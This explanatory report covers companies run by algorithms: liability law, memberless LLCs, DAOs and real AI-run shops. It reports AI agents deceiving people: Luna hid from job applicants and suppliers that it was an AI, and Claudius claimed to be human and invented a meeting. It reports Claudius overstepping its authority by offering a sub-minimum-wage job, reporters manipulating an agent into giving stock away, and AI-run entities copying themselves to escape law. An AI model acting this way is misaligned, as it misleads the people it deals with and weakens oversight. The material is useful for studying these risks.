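# Companies run by algorithms, and the rules for explaining and limiting automated economic decisions

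## What an algorithmically run company is, and who answers for it today

An algorithmically run company is one in which software makes the business decisions, such as what to stock, what to charge and whom to pay, without routine human approval. People may still own it, work for it or buy from it. It is an AI-run company if its manager is an AI agent, a software system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, such as ordering stock or signing a contract. Lawmakers have started to write rules for such firms. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports on a draft bill in Delaware that would let AI agents manage companies.

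Two bodies of law apply to companies run by algorithms. Company law determines who may run a business and who pays its debts. A newer and patchier set of rules covers automated decisions, which software makes about a person or a transaction without meaningful human involvement.

### How much the software decides

The law firm Freshfields describes a spectrum from AI-assisted decisions towards systems that decide and act under human oversight. A company managed by software is further along that spectrum. In an invented example of these steps, Ana owns a small company that imports bicycle lamps and sells them online.

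At first the software only advises. It forecasts that sales will double in October and recommends an order of 4,000 lamps, and Ana decides whether to place it. Later she installs a pricing program that changes the price of a lamp forty times a day. Nobody approves the changes, so the software now sets the prices, but Ana still runs the firm. She picked the program, set its upper and lower bounds and can switch it off. Finally she hands the whole business to an AI agent, which chooses the products, the suppliers and the prices, and whether to keep the pricing program. Ana still owns the company but no longer manages it.

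The boundaries between these degrees are not sharp. A manager who clicks "accept" on every recommendation has moved the company from advice to automated decision, even though the software is the same. Credit scoring, hiring software and trading algorithms mostly belong to the middle degree, where people run the firm but let software decide one kind of question.

### What company law does for the lamp seller

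Ana's company has legal personality, which means it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. The company itself holds the warehouse lease and owes the debt to the lamp factory. A company is thus a legal person that is not a human being. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, points out that companies are still groups of people, and that one can trace a company's decisions back to those people. States have occasionally gone further and given legal personality to a river in New Zealand and to temples in India. Chesterman thinks they could also give it to AI systems, but for now should not.

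Under limited liability, owners can lose what they put into a company but do not owe its debts. Say a lamp battery catches fire and burns down a customer's garage, and a court awards the customer $300,000, but the company has only $40,000. Ana loses her company but keeps her house, and the customer collects at most $40,000. If Ana used the company to commit fraud or injustice, a court can order her to pay anyway, which lawyers call piercing the veil.

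A company needs others to act for it. Under the law of agency, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, and the agent's deals bind whoever the agent acts for. An AI agent is not a person, so it is not an agent in this sense, but its deals can still bind the company. Chesterman explains that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and similar frameworks validate contracts made by software, and that courts treat the software as an extension of its user, much as they would a pen. If the ordering program buys 40,000 lamps where Ana wanted 4,000, the default position is that the company has bought 40,000.

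The rules are slightly different for harm to outsiders. If Ana's driver carelessly hits a cyclist on a delivery, the company pays even if it did nothing wrong itself. This is called vicarious liability, and in England it does not extend to software. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to Whittaker's summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the statement reasons that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does because the system is not a legal person. The injured person must instead rely on a contract, or on a claim against a person or company whose own carelessness let the harm happen.

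Finally, directors manage the company or oversee those who do. A director is a fiduciary, which the textbook publisher Lumen Learning defines as a person who holds power for another's benefit. Southgate, a solicitor, notes that British directors owe their duties to the company, not to shareholders or anyone else, and that the company has the right to sue over a breach. The customer with the burnt garage therefore cannot sue Ana for failing in her duties as a director.

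Delaware law requires less human involvement in an algorithmically run company than one might expect. Under the Delaware Code's *Incorporators; how corporation formed; purposes*, any person, partnership, association or corporation can form a corporation by filing a certificate. Legal personality and limited liability follow from the filing, whoever runs the business afterwards. The Code's *Board of directors* requires every director to be "a natural person" and the business to be run "by or under the direction of" the board. The second requirement puts the board in charge but doesn't specify how much the directors must do.

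The same section protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on its officers and employees, or on an outside expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. An AI agent's recommendation does not fit this protection well, because the experts it covers are also persons. Directors' duties also assume that a director has a mind. A British director must act in the way he or she "considers, in good faith," most likely to promote the company's success, and it is hard to say what good faith would mean for a program.

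### Targets, and what holds managers back

A recurring worry is that such companies will pursue objectives detached from the common good. The software maximises a measured target, usually profit, and anything else counts only to the extent that it affects that target. For example, noise from a warehouse at 3 a.m. counts if the neighbours can get the lease cancelled, because that could reduce profit.

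Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argued that large corporations are already artificial agents, even without AI managers. They have their own goals and plans, but Kuipers argued that they have no conscience because a corporation cannot feel shame or guilt. Kuipers added that some corporations treat legal penalties as a cost of doing business. The people inside a company, however, can feel shame and guilt, and they can go to prison.

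Suppose a cheaper battery would save Ana's company $20,000 but break a safety rule, and the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of finding out and imposing a $150,000 fine. The expected fine is $15,000, so a manager who maximises expected profit buys the battery. Doubling the fine would raise the expected fine to $30,000 and deter the manager if the company could pay it. But limited liability means a fine can't take more than the company has, which weakens the deterrent for small companies. If Ana's company has only $40,000, including the savings from the battery, its expected loss is a tenth of that, or $4,000.

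Ana can do the same calculation and still refuse to sell a battery that catches fire. She might think it wrong, not want her friends to know, or fear a criminal charge. Software that manages the company has no friends and can't be jailed, and it has something like scruples only if its developers managed to train them in. The remaining restraints are financial, namely fines the company can't avoid and business lost to a bad reputation if it plans to keep trading under the same name. According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre conclude that AI-run companies would largely escape the law.

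People disagree about what human-run companies owe the public. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919) the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court found that the founders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had failed in their duty to a shareholder, eBay, by protecting the company's culture at the expense of shareholder value. Kuipers reads the American cases more loosely, as allowing directors to consider employees, customers or the environment if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interest. British law takes a middle position called "enlightened shareholder value". According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), directors work for the benefit of the members, meaning the shareholders, while having regard to matters such as employees' interests and the effect on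 the community. An older defence of profit-seeking is Adam Smith's invisible hand, the argument that a firm chasing profit serves the public by competing for its custom. Someone who accepts that argument will not object to a profit target in itself. The battery case is a problem on any of these views, because the profit came from breaking a rule.

### Explaining, limiting, auditing and paying

Lawmakers and engineers have four tools for automated decisions, which public debate often confuses. An explanation is an account of why a particular decision was reached. A hard limit is a constraint, such as a spending cap, that separate software enforces regardless of what the deciding algorithm proposes. An audit is an examination of the system or its records against a stated standard by someone other than the system's operator. Liability requires someone to pay for harm after it has occurred.

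A German court case concerned a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. In April 2025 a user asked the chatbot whether the company's two managing directors, doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, but neither man had the qualification, and two other titles it gave them don't exist. According to the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the company argued that nobody could establish whether the answer came from the wording of the question, bad training data, missing safeguards or some mixture of these.

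The false answers were never explained, but the company was able to limit the chatbot. After a warning letter, it had its contractor add an instruction and a filter that suppresses the German word for a specialist doctor, and the false answers stopped. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which heard the case in May 2026, reasoned that anyone who can stop the answers that easily has control over the chatbot, and that its statements are the company's own conduct. It made no difference that the chatbot was a "black box". The court added that the company could reasonably have prevented the answers before launch, since patients were bound to ask about qualifications. An audit that included such a question would have had a fair chance of catching the fault.

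The filter was crude, because blocking the word also stopped the chatbot from mentioning the specialist titles that Aesthetify's website had truthfully advertised for its staff doctors.

People could also be held liable in this case. For each further breach, the court threatened the company with a fine of up to €250,000 or its managing directors with up to six months' detention.

These tools can also work against each other. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) lists a pending bill that would have required outside audits of systems that make consequential decisions and let people appeal the outcome. Another pending bill on the list would have created a presumption against liability for AI products certified by an approved private body. A claimant could try to rebut that presumption, but certification would still make it harder for an injured person to collect.

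### The default: the company pays

Today, a company is by default responsible for what its software does. The case usually cited is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought flights for C$1,630.36, applied in time, and got no refund.

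Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Press reports later attributed those words to the airline, but they are Rivers's paraphrase. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all of the website. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

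The decision is a narrow basis for the weight placed on it. It came from a small-claims tribunal, and the airline put in no evidence about how its chatbot worked. Rivers also rejected a defence based on the airline's contract terms because Air Canada never filed the relevant terms, so the case doesn't show what effect a well-drafted disclaimer would have. The ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, and Rivers found that lack without examining how the airline had built or tested the chatbot.

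Lawyers disagree about where this leads. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Canadian and German rulings as signs that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable, even without fault, for what their website chatbots tell customers. The German court has allowed an appeal, and DLA Piper had found no similar American decision by June 2026. The British taskforce puts more weight on fault. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains the taskforce's view that a court would probably treat a website chatbot's statements as the business's own, but should judge negligence by whether the design, testing and deployment were careless, not by the output. The two readings diverge further as software acts more independently. Under the British reading, a company that tested its AI manager carefully may owe nothing for a harm that nobody could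 foresee, and the victim bears the loss.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It defines AI broadly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, no defendant was known to have won with that plea, so the law was a precaution. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read it as shutting out all evidence about the AI system. The enacted text addresses this objection by allowing defendants to bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, and claimants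 still have to prove their case.

In a California court, the lamp company therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the agent ordered the batteries by itself. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that the battery factory was to blame. AB 316 does not change limited liability. If the company is the one that used the AI, the judgment is against the company and can be collected only from the company's assets. A court would have to decide whether Ana also "used" the agent by switching it on and leaving it to run the business.

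## The company with no members, and organisations run by blockchain code

Ana still owned the lamp company after she handed its management to an AI agent. Since 2014, American law professors have argued over whether an owner like her could leave too, and the company could keep trading with no people in it. The argument began long before AI agents could run a shop, and it is about what ordinary company statutes already allow.

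Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, started from the fact that Bitcoin let a program hold and send money without a bank, and so without the proof of identity that banks demand. Bayern imagined software running a network of vending machines. It would pay someone in bitcoin to install and restock a machine, check that the job was done, and spend the takings on more machines. To lease a site or sue a supplier, the program would also need legal personality, and Bayern thought it could use a company's.

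### How to leave a company to a program

The company in question is an LLC, or limited liability company, a flexible American form whose owners are called members. Its main rules stand in an operating agreement, a private contract that the members write themselves. In Ana's hands Bayern's technique would go like this:

1. Ana files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
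3. She transfers the program, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. She withdraws, and the LLC has no members.

The second step is the most important. It relies on what Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, call the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle", under which an operating agreement can adopt the state or output of a physical system as the company's own acts. The program remains a piece of property with no rights, but its orders count as the company's. The program can also be very simple. In *Human Indignity*, a reading of this literature, the AI-safety researcher Yampolskiy (2018) points out that a few "if" statements or a random decision generator would be enough.

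An agreement that hands everything to software might be too vague for a court to enforce. Bayern replies that American courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the drafter can make this one as definite as necessary.

The fourth step runs into the rules on dissolution, the formal start of closing a company down. Several states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Section 701(a)(3) of that act dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. The 90 days allow for ordinary gaps, such as when the last parent in a family company dies and the children have thirty days to decide whether to join. Ana's company would seem to face dissolution after three months.

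Bayern's way round this depends on the difference between mandatory rules and default rules, which apply only if the members haven't agreed otherwise. Section 110(c) of the model act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot override, including dissolution by a court for fraud, oppression or illegality. The 90-day limit isn't on the list, so on Bayern's reading Ana could write "900 years" into the agreement before she leaves. An official comment from 2013 supports this reading, since it treats everything in section 701 as a default except dissolution by a court or by the state. New York's statute is more explicit, giving a memberless LLC 180 days or whatever other period the operating agreement provides.

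Even if the deadline passes and the LLC is dissolved, it continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs. This can take years, during which the LLC can still sue and be sued.

### Companies that own each other

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) offers an alternative for readers who doubted the memberless LLC. Ana forms two LLCs, A and B, each bound by its operating agreement to follow the program. She has each company admit the other as a member, then withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, so the 90-day period never starts. Delaware's corporation law addresses a similar problem by denying votes to shares that a subsidiary holds in its parent corporation, because managers could otherwise use those shares to keep themselves in power. Typical LLC statutes have no such rule.

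An LLC could also keep its members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines one with 1,000 members, strangers scattered across the country who are each paid a small sum to join. Any business decision or change to the operating agreement needs the consent of 990 members, and 20 have accepted a further payment to vote no every time, though 11 would be enough to block any proposal. In practice, the agreement can no longer change. Bayern contrasts this with leaving Ana as the sole member, in which case she could rewrite the agreement whenever she liked and take the profits, so the program would remain autonomous only as long as she chose not to intervene.

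The main published critic is Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. By Bayern's account, the critique rests partly on definitions. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so an LLC that loses its last member would stop being an LLC. Scherer also noticed that the statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which suggests that the legislature expected managers to be human.

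Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute gives an LLC without members 180 days or more to find one. Virginia allows an LLC to be formed without members and sets no default time limit for finding them. These rules allow for "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client wants one. As for the pronouns, companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. Bayern has the stronger argument about the wording of the statutes.

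Scherer's broader objection is harder to answer. Courts sometimes refuse to follow a statute's wording when the result would be absurd, and a judge might find it absurd to leave a company deliberately to a machine. Bayern replies with an example in which the challenge comes after the deal is done. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out who the owner is eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. Bayern sees no wrong that would justify returning the house to the seller, who would also keep the money, or having the state auction it. He also doubts that the neighbours would have any legal claim.

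This is a good argument for leaving finished deals alone. It is a weaker argument for letting the company continue, because a judge could uphold the sale and still order the company to wind up. Bayern accepts that the state could seek such an order. The 2019 essay cites no ruling on a company that its founder had left to software, so the dispute is about how judges would rule in the first such case.

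German lawyers have debated a similar kind of company since 1915. Germany's limited company, the GmbH, needs a person to found it, but it can later lose its only member, for instance by acquiring all its own shares or by inheriting them when the member dies. Bayern and colleagues report that the prevailing German view is that such a company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves, partly because nobody is left to make decisions. They think this reason is much weaker if software can make those decisions.

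### What a wrongdoer would gain

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, largely accepted Bayern's construction and was horrified by it. LoPucki doubted that the memberless LLC was valid under either the model act or New York law, but thought the pair of companies that own each other seemed sound. LoPucki also argued that ordinary corporations would serve just as well.

Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, but the section that provides for a board also lets a corporation's founding certificate specify a different arrangement. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, with a certificate stating that it had no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. Delaware registered the corporation, accepted its annual tax report without the name of a director, and still listed it in good standing in August 2017. A registry's acceptance is weaker evidence than a court's ruling,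 and the corporation still relied on a person, LoPucki, to fill in its tax report.

LoPucki's central claim is that companies without people would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where having no people helps most. Part of the advantage is that shame and prison can't deter them. LoPucki also stresses that a program can do more if it has a company. A program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom can collect the bitcoin by itself, but it can't rent a building with the money, open a bank account or sue anyone. A false human identity would help, but creating one is a crime and someone will eventually want to meet the person. A company avoids both problems because it is a lawful identity and customers are used to dealing with a different employee each time.

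Such companies are also easy to copy. LoPucki found places where one could form a company within an hour, or for as little as seventy dollars. Each copy is a separate legal person, so a court order against one does not affect the others. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of banning such companies. If a program had a company in each, one would survive on average. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about 65 per cent.

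The founder may also benefit. Someone who tells a program only to maximise its return, and then gives up control, has not intended a crime the program later commits, so prosecutors may have to charge recklessness instead. Bayern is less sure that founders would escape responsibility. Limited liability doesn't excuse a person's own negligence, and releasing an unreasonably dangerous program could be negligent. Yampolskiy describes a worse case, in which one such company sets up another to break the law on its behalf and then cease to exist.

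Bayern had argued that all this changes little, because a program can already do the same things with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki answers that the collaborator may balk at murder, can go to prison, and can't be duplicated. That seems right for a collaborator who is really in charge, but it is less clear for one who only signs. LoPucki describes an industry of nominee directors, who lend their names to companies and follow instructions, and reports that two of them had each held more than 4,000 directorships. A company with such a director may involve no more human judgement than a company without one, and a law that only required a human name on the form would not prevent this.

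### Why a ban would be hard to enforce

Bayern wrote that legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws if they disliked the result. LoPucki thinks competition between governments for company registrations makes this close to impossible.

Under the internal affairs doctrine, a company can do business almost anywhere and still be governed by the company law of the place where it registered. If Ohio banned companies without people, a company registered in Nevada could still own a warehouse in Ohio, and Nevada law would determine whether it needed a human manager. The doctrine also underlies the fear that machine corporations, meaning AI-run companies with no human in real control, would register abroad. Bayern relies on it too, since the technique needs only one permissive state to work across the country.

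Governments also earn money from registering companies. LoPucki reports that registrations brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenues in 2005. A state that adds restrictions loses customers to one that doesn't, and a company already registered there can leave without moving its warehouse. It can merge into a new company elsewhere, convert itself by filing a form where both states allow it, or sell its assets to the new company and dissolve.

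A government that banned such companies would also have to find them. LoPucki cites an experiment in which J.C. Sharman and other researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents. In an earlier test, Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation with a hired director and hired shareholders, and then an account for it at one of the five largest American banks. The only identification he had to supply was a scan of a driving licence with an old address.

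Yampolskiy shares the pessimism about reform, but LoPucki's account leaves governments more room to act than the conclusion suggests. A state can seize property within its borders and set conditions for foreign companies that want to trade there. California, Japan and India already apply some of their own company law to foreign-registered companies really based in their territory. A ban on doing business would therefore work reasonably well against a lamp warehouse but badly against a cloud-storage service that exists only online. LoPucki replies that governments have seldom used these powers, and that the existing rules mostly govern relations between shareholders and directors, which hardly matter in a company that has neither.

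The history of ownership disclosure since 2018 partly supports both sides, because reform proved possible but did not last for domestic companies. LoPucki wrote when Congress had spent almost a decade on a bill to make companies name the people behind them, and quoted a forecast that gave an earlier version a 1 per cent chance of passing. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and companies began reporting their owners to the Treasury in 2024. In March 2025, little more than a year after reporting began, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States.

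### Blockchain organisations and the partnership trap

Unlike Bayern's company without people, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) usually starts as a large group of people who have not formed a company. Its rules and funds are held in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically when their conditions are met. Token holders vote on proposals, and the code carries out the result.

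The best-known early example was The DAO, which in 2016 collected about $150 million in the cryptocurrency ether to invest by vote. Within weeks, someone exploited a flaw in its code and drained roughly a third of the money. The code had worked as written, and no officer had the power to reverse the transfer. The people who ran the Ethereum network rescued the funds by adopting a new version of the blockchain's history, known as a hard fork. Rodrigues (2018) describes The DAO's "uneasy fit" in existing organisational law.

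Under the uniform partnership act in American law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners without registering it are a partnership by default, even if they did not intend to form one. Partners do not have limited liability. If a partnership had sold the lamp battery that burnt down the garage, the customer could pursue the partners personally for any part of the $300,000 that the business could not pay. A token holder who has voted twice on a blockchain organisation's website may also be personally liable as a partner.

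In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of American derivatives markets, tested whether such an organisation could be sued. It accused Ooki DAO of offering leveraged cryptocurrency trades without registering. A company called bZeroX had run the trading software until it passed control to the DAO in 2021, which the Commission said was an attempt to escape regulation. The company and its two founders settled for $250,000 in September 2022. The DAO had no office and no registered agent to receive court papers, so the Commission submitted them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum.

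Several cryptocurrency groups objected that this was not proper service and that a DAO was only a technology. Judge William Orrick disagreed, holding in December 2022 that Ooki DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together under a common name, and that it plainly knew about the case. He also had the Commission serve the two founders, who held tokens. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 he entered a default judgment, holding that it was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned it permanently from trading and ordered its website shut down.

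The DAO never defended itself, so nobody contested the Commission's account of the facts. The penalty was against the organisation, not individual voters. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a private lawsuit over the same software, users who had lost money in a 2021 theft sued for negligence. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego allowed the case to proceed on the theory that token holders were partners and could therefore be personally liable.

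*Samuels v. Lido DAO* applied that theory to large investors. Lido runs a service that pools people's ether and earns rewards for helping to operate the Ethereum network. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money, and sued, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that Samuels had plausibly described Lido as a general partnership. He kept the investment firms Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly in the case as possible partners. He dismissed the claims against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged enough about its part in running Lido. A judge at that stage assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the firms owed anything. But it meant that an investor who helped to govern a DAO could be liable for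 everything the DAO owed.

### Statutes that give a DAO a company

A DAO can avoid this by registering. Wyoming brought DAOs into its LLC law in 2021, and Kashin (2023) notes that the change drew criticism almost at once. The Marshall Islands, which has long had a business registering foreign ships and companies, passed its own DAO act in 2022.

Wyoming and the Marshall Islands both treat a registered DAO as a form of LLC, so its members have limited liability. Both also require a local agent. A Wyoming DAO's articles must identify the smart contract that helps to manage it but need not list its members, while the Marshall Islands requires a DAO to disclose who holds a large share of the voting rights. Small holders can remain anonymous in either place. Someone who has lost money to a registered DAO can therefore serve court papers on its agent, but usually has nobody to pursue once the DAO's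 own funds are gone.

Neither statute quite matches Bayern's idea. Wyoming's requires at least one member. The 2021 version allowed an "algorithmically managed" DAO only if its smart contracts could be updated, which ruled out code that nobody could change. Wyoming's statute also dissolves a DAO that has approved no proposal and taken no action for a year. In 2024 Wyoming added a form for nonprofit DAOs with at least 100 members, which also shields members from the organisation's debts. The token holders of Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange, voted to adopt this form in 2025. Argentina's 2026 company law bill also includes provisions on DAOs.

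Legislatures have let code manage an organisation as long as it has members. When an organisation run by code was unregistered, judges treated the people around it as an association or a partnership. Bayern's company would have no members for a court to treat this way, and its legal standing depends on statutory text that no court in these cases had to interpret. Bayern also noted that a program in charge of a company must be able to hire a lawyer when someone sues, or keep one on retainer, because a defendant that fails to appear loses by default. Ooki DAO lost because nobody appeared in court, even though it had human token holders who could have hired a lawyer.

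## Shops run by AI agents: what happened when software managed a business

The vending machine business that Bayern imagined in 2014 has become a standard test for AI agents. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that evaluates such agents, has run most of the tests, some of them with the AI developer Anthropic. The tests include a snack shop in an office, a boutique with human staff, and a simulated vending machine that more than sixty models have managed. Bayern proposed giving the business away to a program, but nobody did that in these tests. The real shops have a human-owned company behind the agent, like Ana's lamp company after she hands over its management.

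### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic and Andon Labs set up the first shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in early 2025. It had a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, managed the shop. Willison, a programmer, quotes its main instruction in a blog post titled *Project Vend*: "Your task is to generate profits". Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

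The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices and use the chat program Slack to talk to its customers, who were Anthropic's employees. Anthropic told it to email Andon Labs for physical work, for which Andon Labs charged by the hour. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, though nobody told the agent.

The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where employees could get the same drink for free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Its largest loss came after one employee requested tungsten cubes as a joke, when it bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees,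 who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but resumed them within days.

At the end of March 2025 the agent began to write as if it were human. It described a conversation with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs named Sarah, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that software can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal only after recording an invented meeting at which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

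The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave the agent a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always displayed what each item had cost. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them.

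Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to make the first one stricter. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks they had the same blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model, which is a reason to doubt any plan to supervise an AI manager with a copy of itself.

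Twice in this phase the agents nearly broke the law, apparently without detecting the problem. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until someone mentioned the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. Later, after a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. People caught both mistakes in conversation. Anthropic controlled purchases more firmly by giving the agent no means of paying, so a human had to approve every order.

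Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try to break the system in their own newsroom, and they succeeded. The agent started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish as it went broke. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an account in which the reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole inventory.

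The first agents told to make a profit were too generous, which is nearly the opposite of what people usually fear from companies run by algorithms. Anthropic suspects that their training as helpful assistants led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

### Andon Market and its human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real boutique, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. The company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna its corporate credit card, and told it to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit (SFist, 2026). The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, did not expect the shop to make much money.

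Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that it decides what to sell and at what price. The stock includes board games, tote bags and books about AI. Luna also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two full-time workers. The staff were greeting customers and restocking shelves when Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) appeared that month.

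Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. Daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own launch post, says that Luna kept quiet when it judged that the truth would hurt its chances of hiring. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Luna admitted it was an AI only under pressure, for instance when a candidate asked it to turn on its camera, and that it treated suppliers the same way. Withholding a fact is milder than stating a falsehood, but the applicants were real people deciding whether to take a job.

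Luna has been a poor manager. It failed to schedule any staff for opening day and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm under another agent, Mona, had similar problems. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

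KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, a local television report from April, said that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Their doubt was justified if Slashdot's headline about a September visit by the news site SFGATE is fair. It described a store with no customers and nothing useful that was "losing money fast".

It is hard to establish how much Luna decides alone. Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, describes less autonomy. In that account, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day about orders, prices and schedules, mostly without human input, but consults a human "Board" when its tools fail or the strategy is uncertain. Someone on a discussion site had asked for logs separating the decisions Luna makes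 alone from those made with human input, which would be better evidence than the agent's own description.

Andon Labs owns the shop outright, according to Luna's statement to Sherwood News. Fortune reports that Andon Labs is also the workers' formal employer and guarantees their pay. A worker with a grievance can therefore sue it like any other company.

In August 2026, newspapers reported that an AI had fired a human worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) notes that Luna, the AI manager, had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it, so someone had to remind it. Despite its headline, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna issued repeated warnings and recommended dismissal, and that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it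 out. If they genuinely reviewed it, the dismissal was not an automated decision.

A worker still at the shop told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had". Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs, and concedes that covering the dismissal helps market the company. The suspicion is reasonable, and it also applies to most of the figures on how agents behave in business, because they come from Andon Labs too.

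### A simulated year with a vending machine

Unlike a real shop, which has one manager at a time, a simulation can test many models on the same year of business. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a vending machine on a San Francisco street for one simulated year. The agent searches for wholesalers, orders from them by email, and moves the goods from a storeroom into the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

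Andon Labs made this second version harsher than the first, using what it had learned from real vending machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after agreeing to them, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers may demand refunds at any time. A full run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

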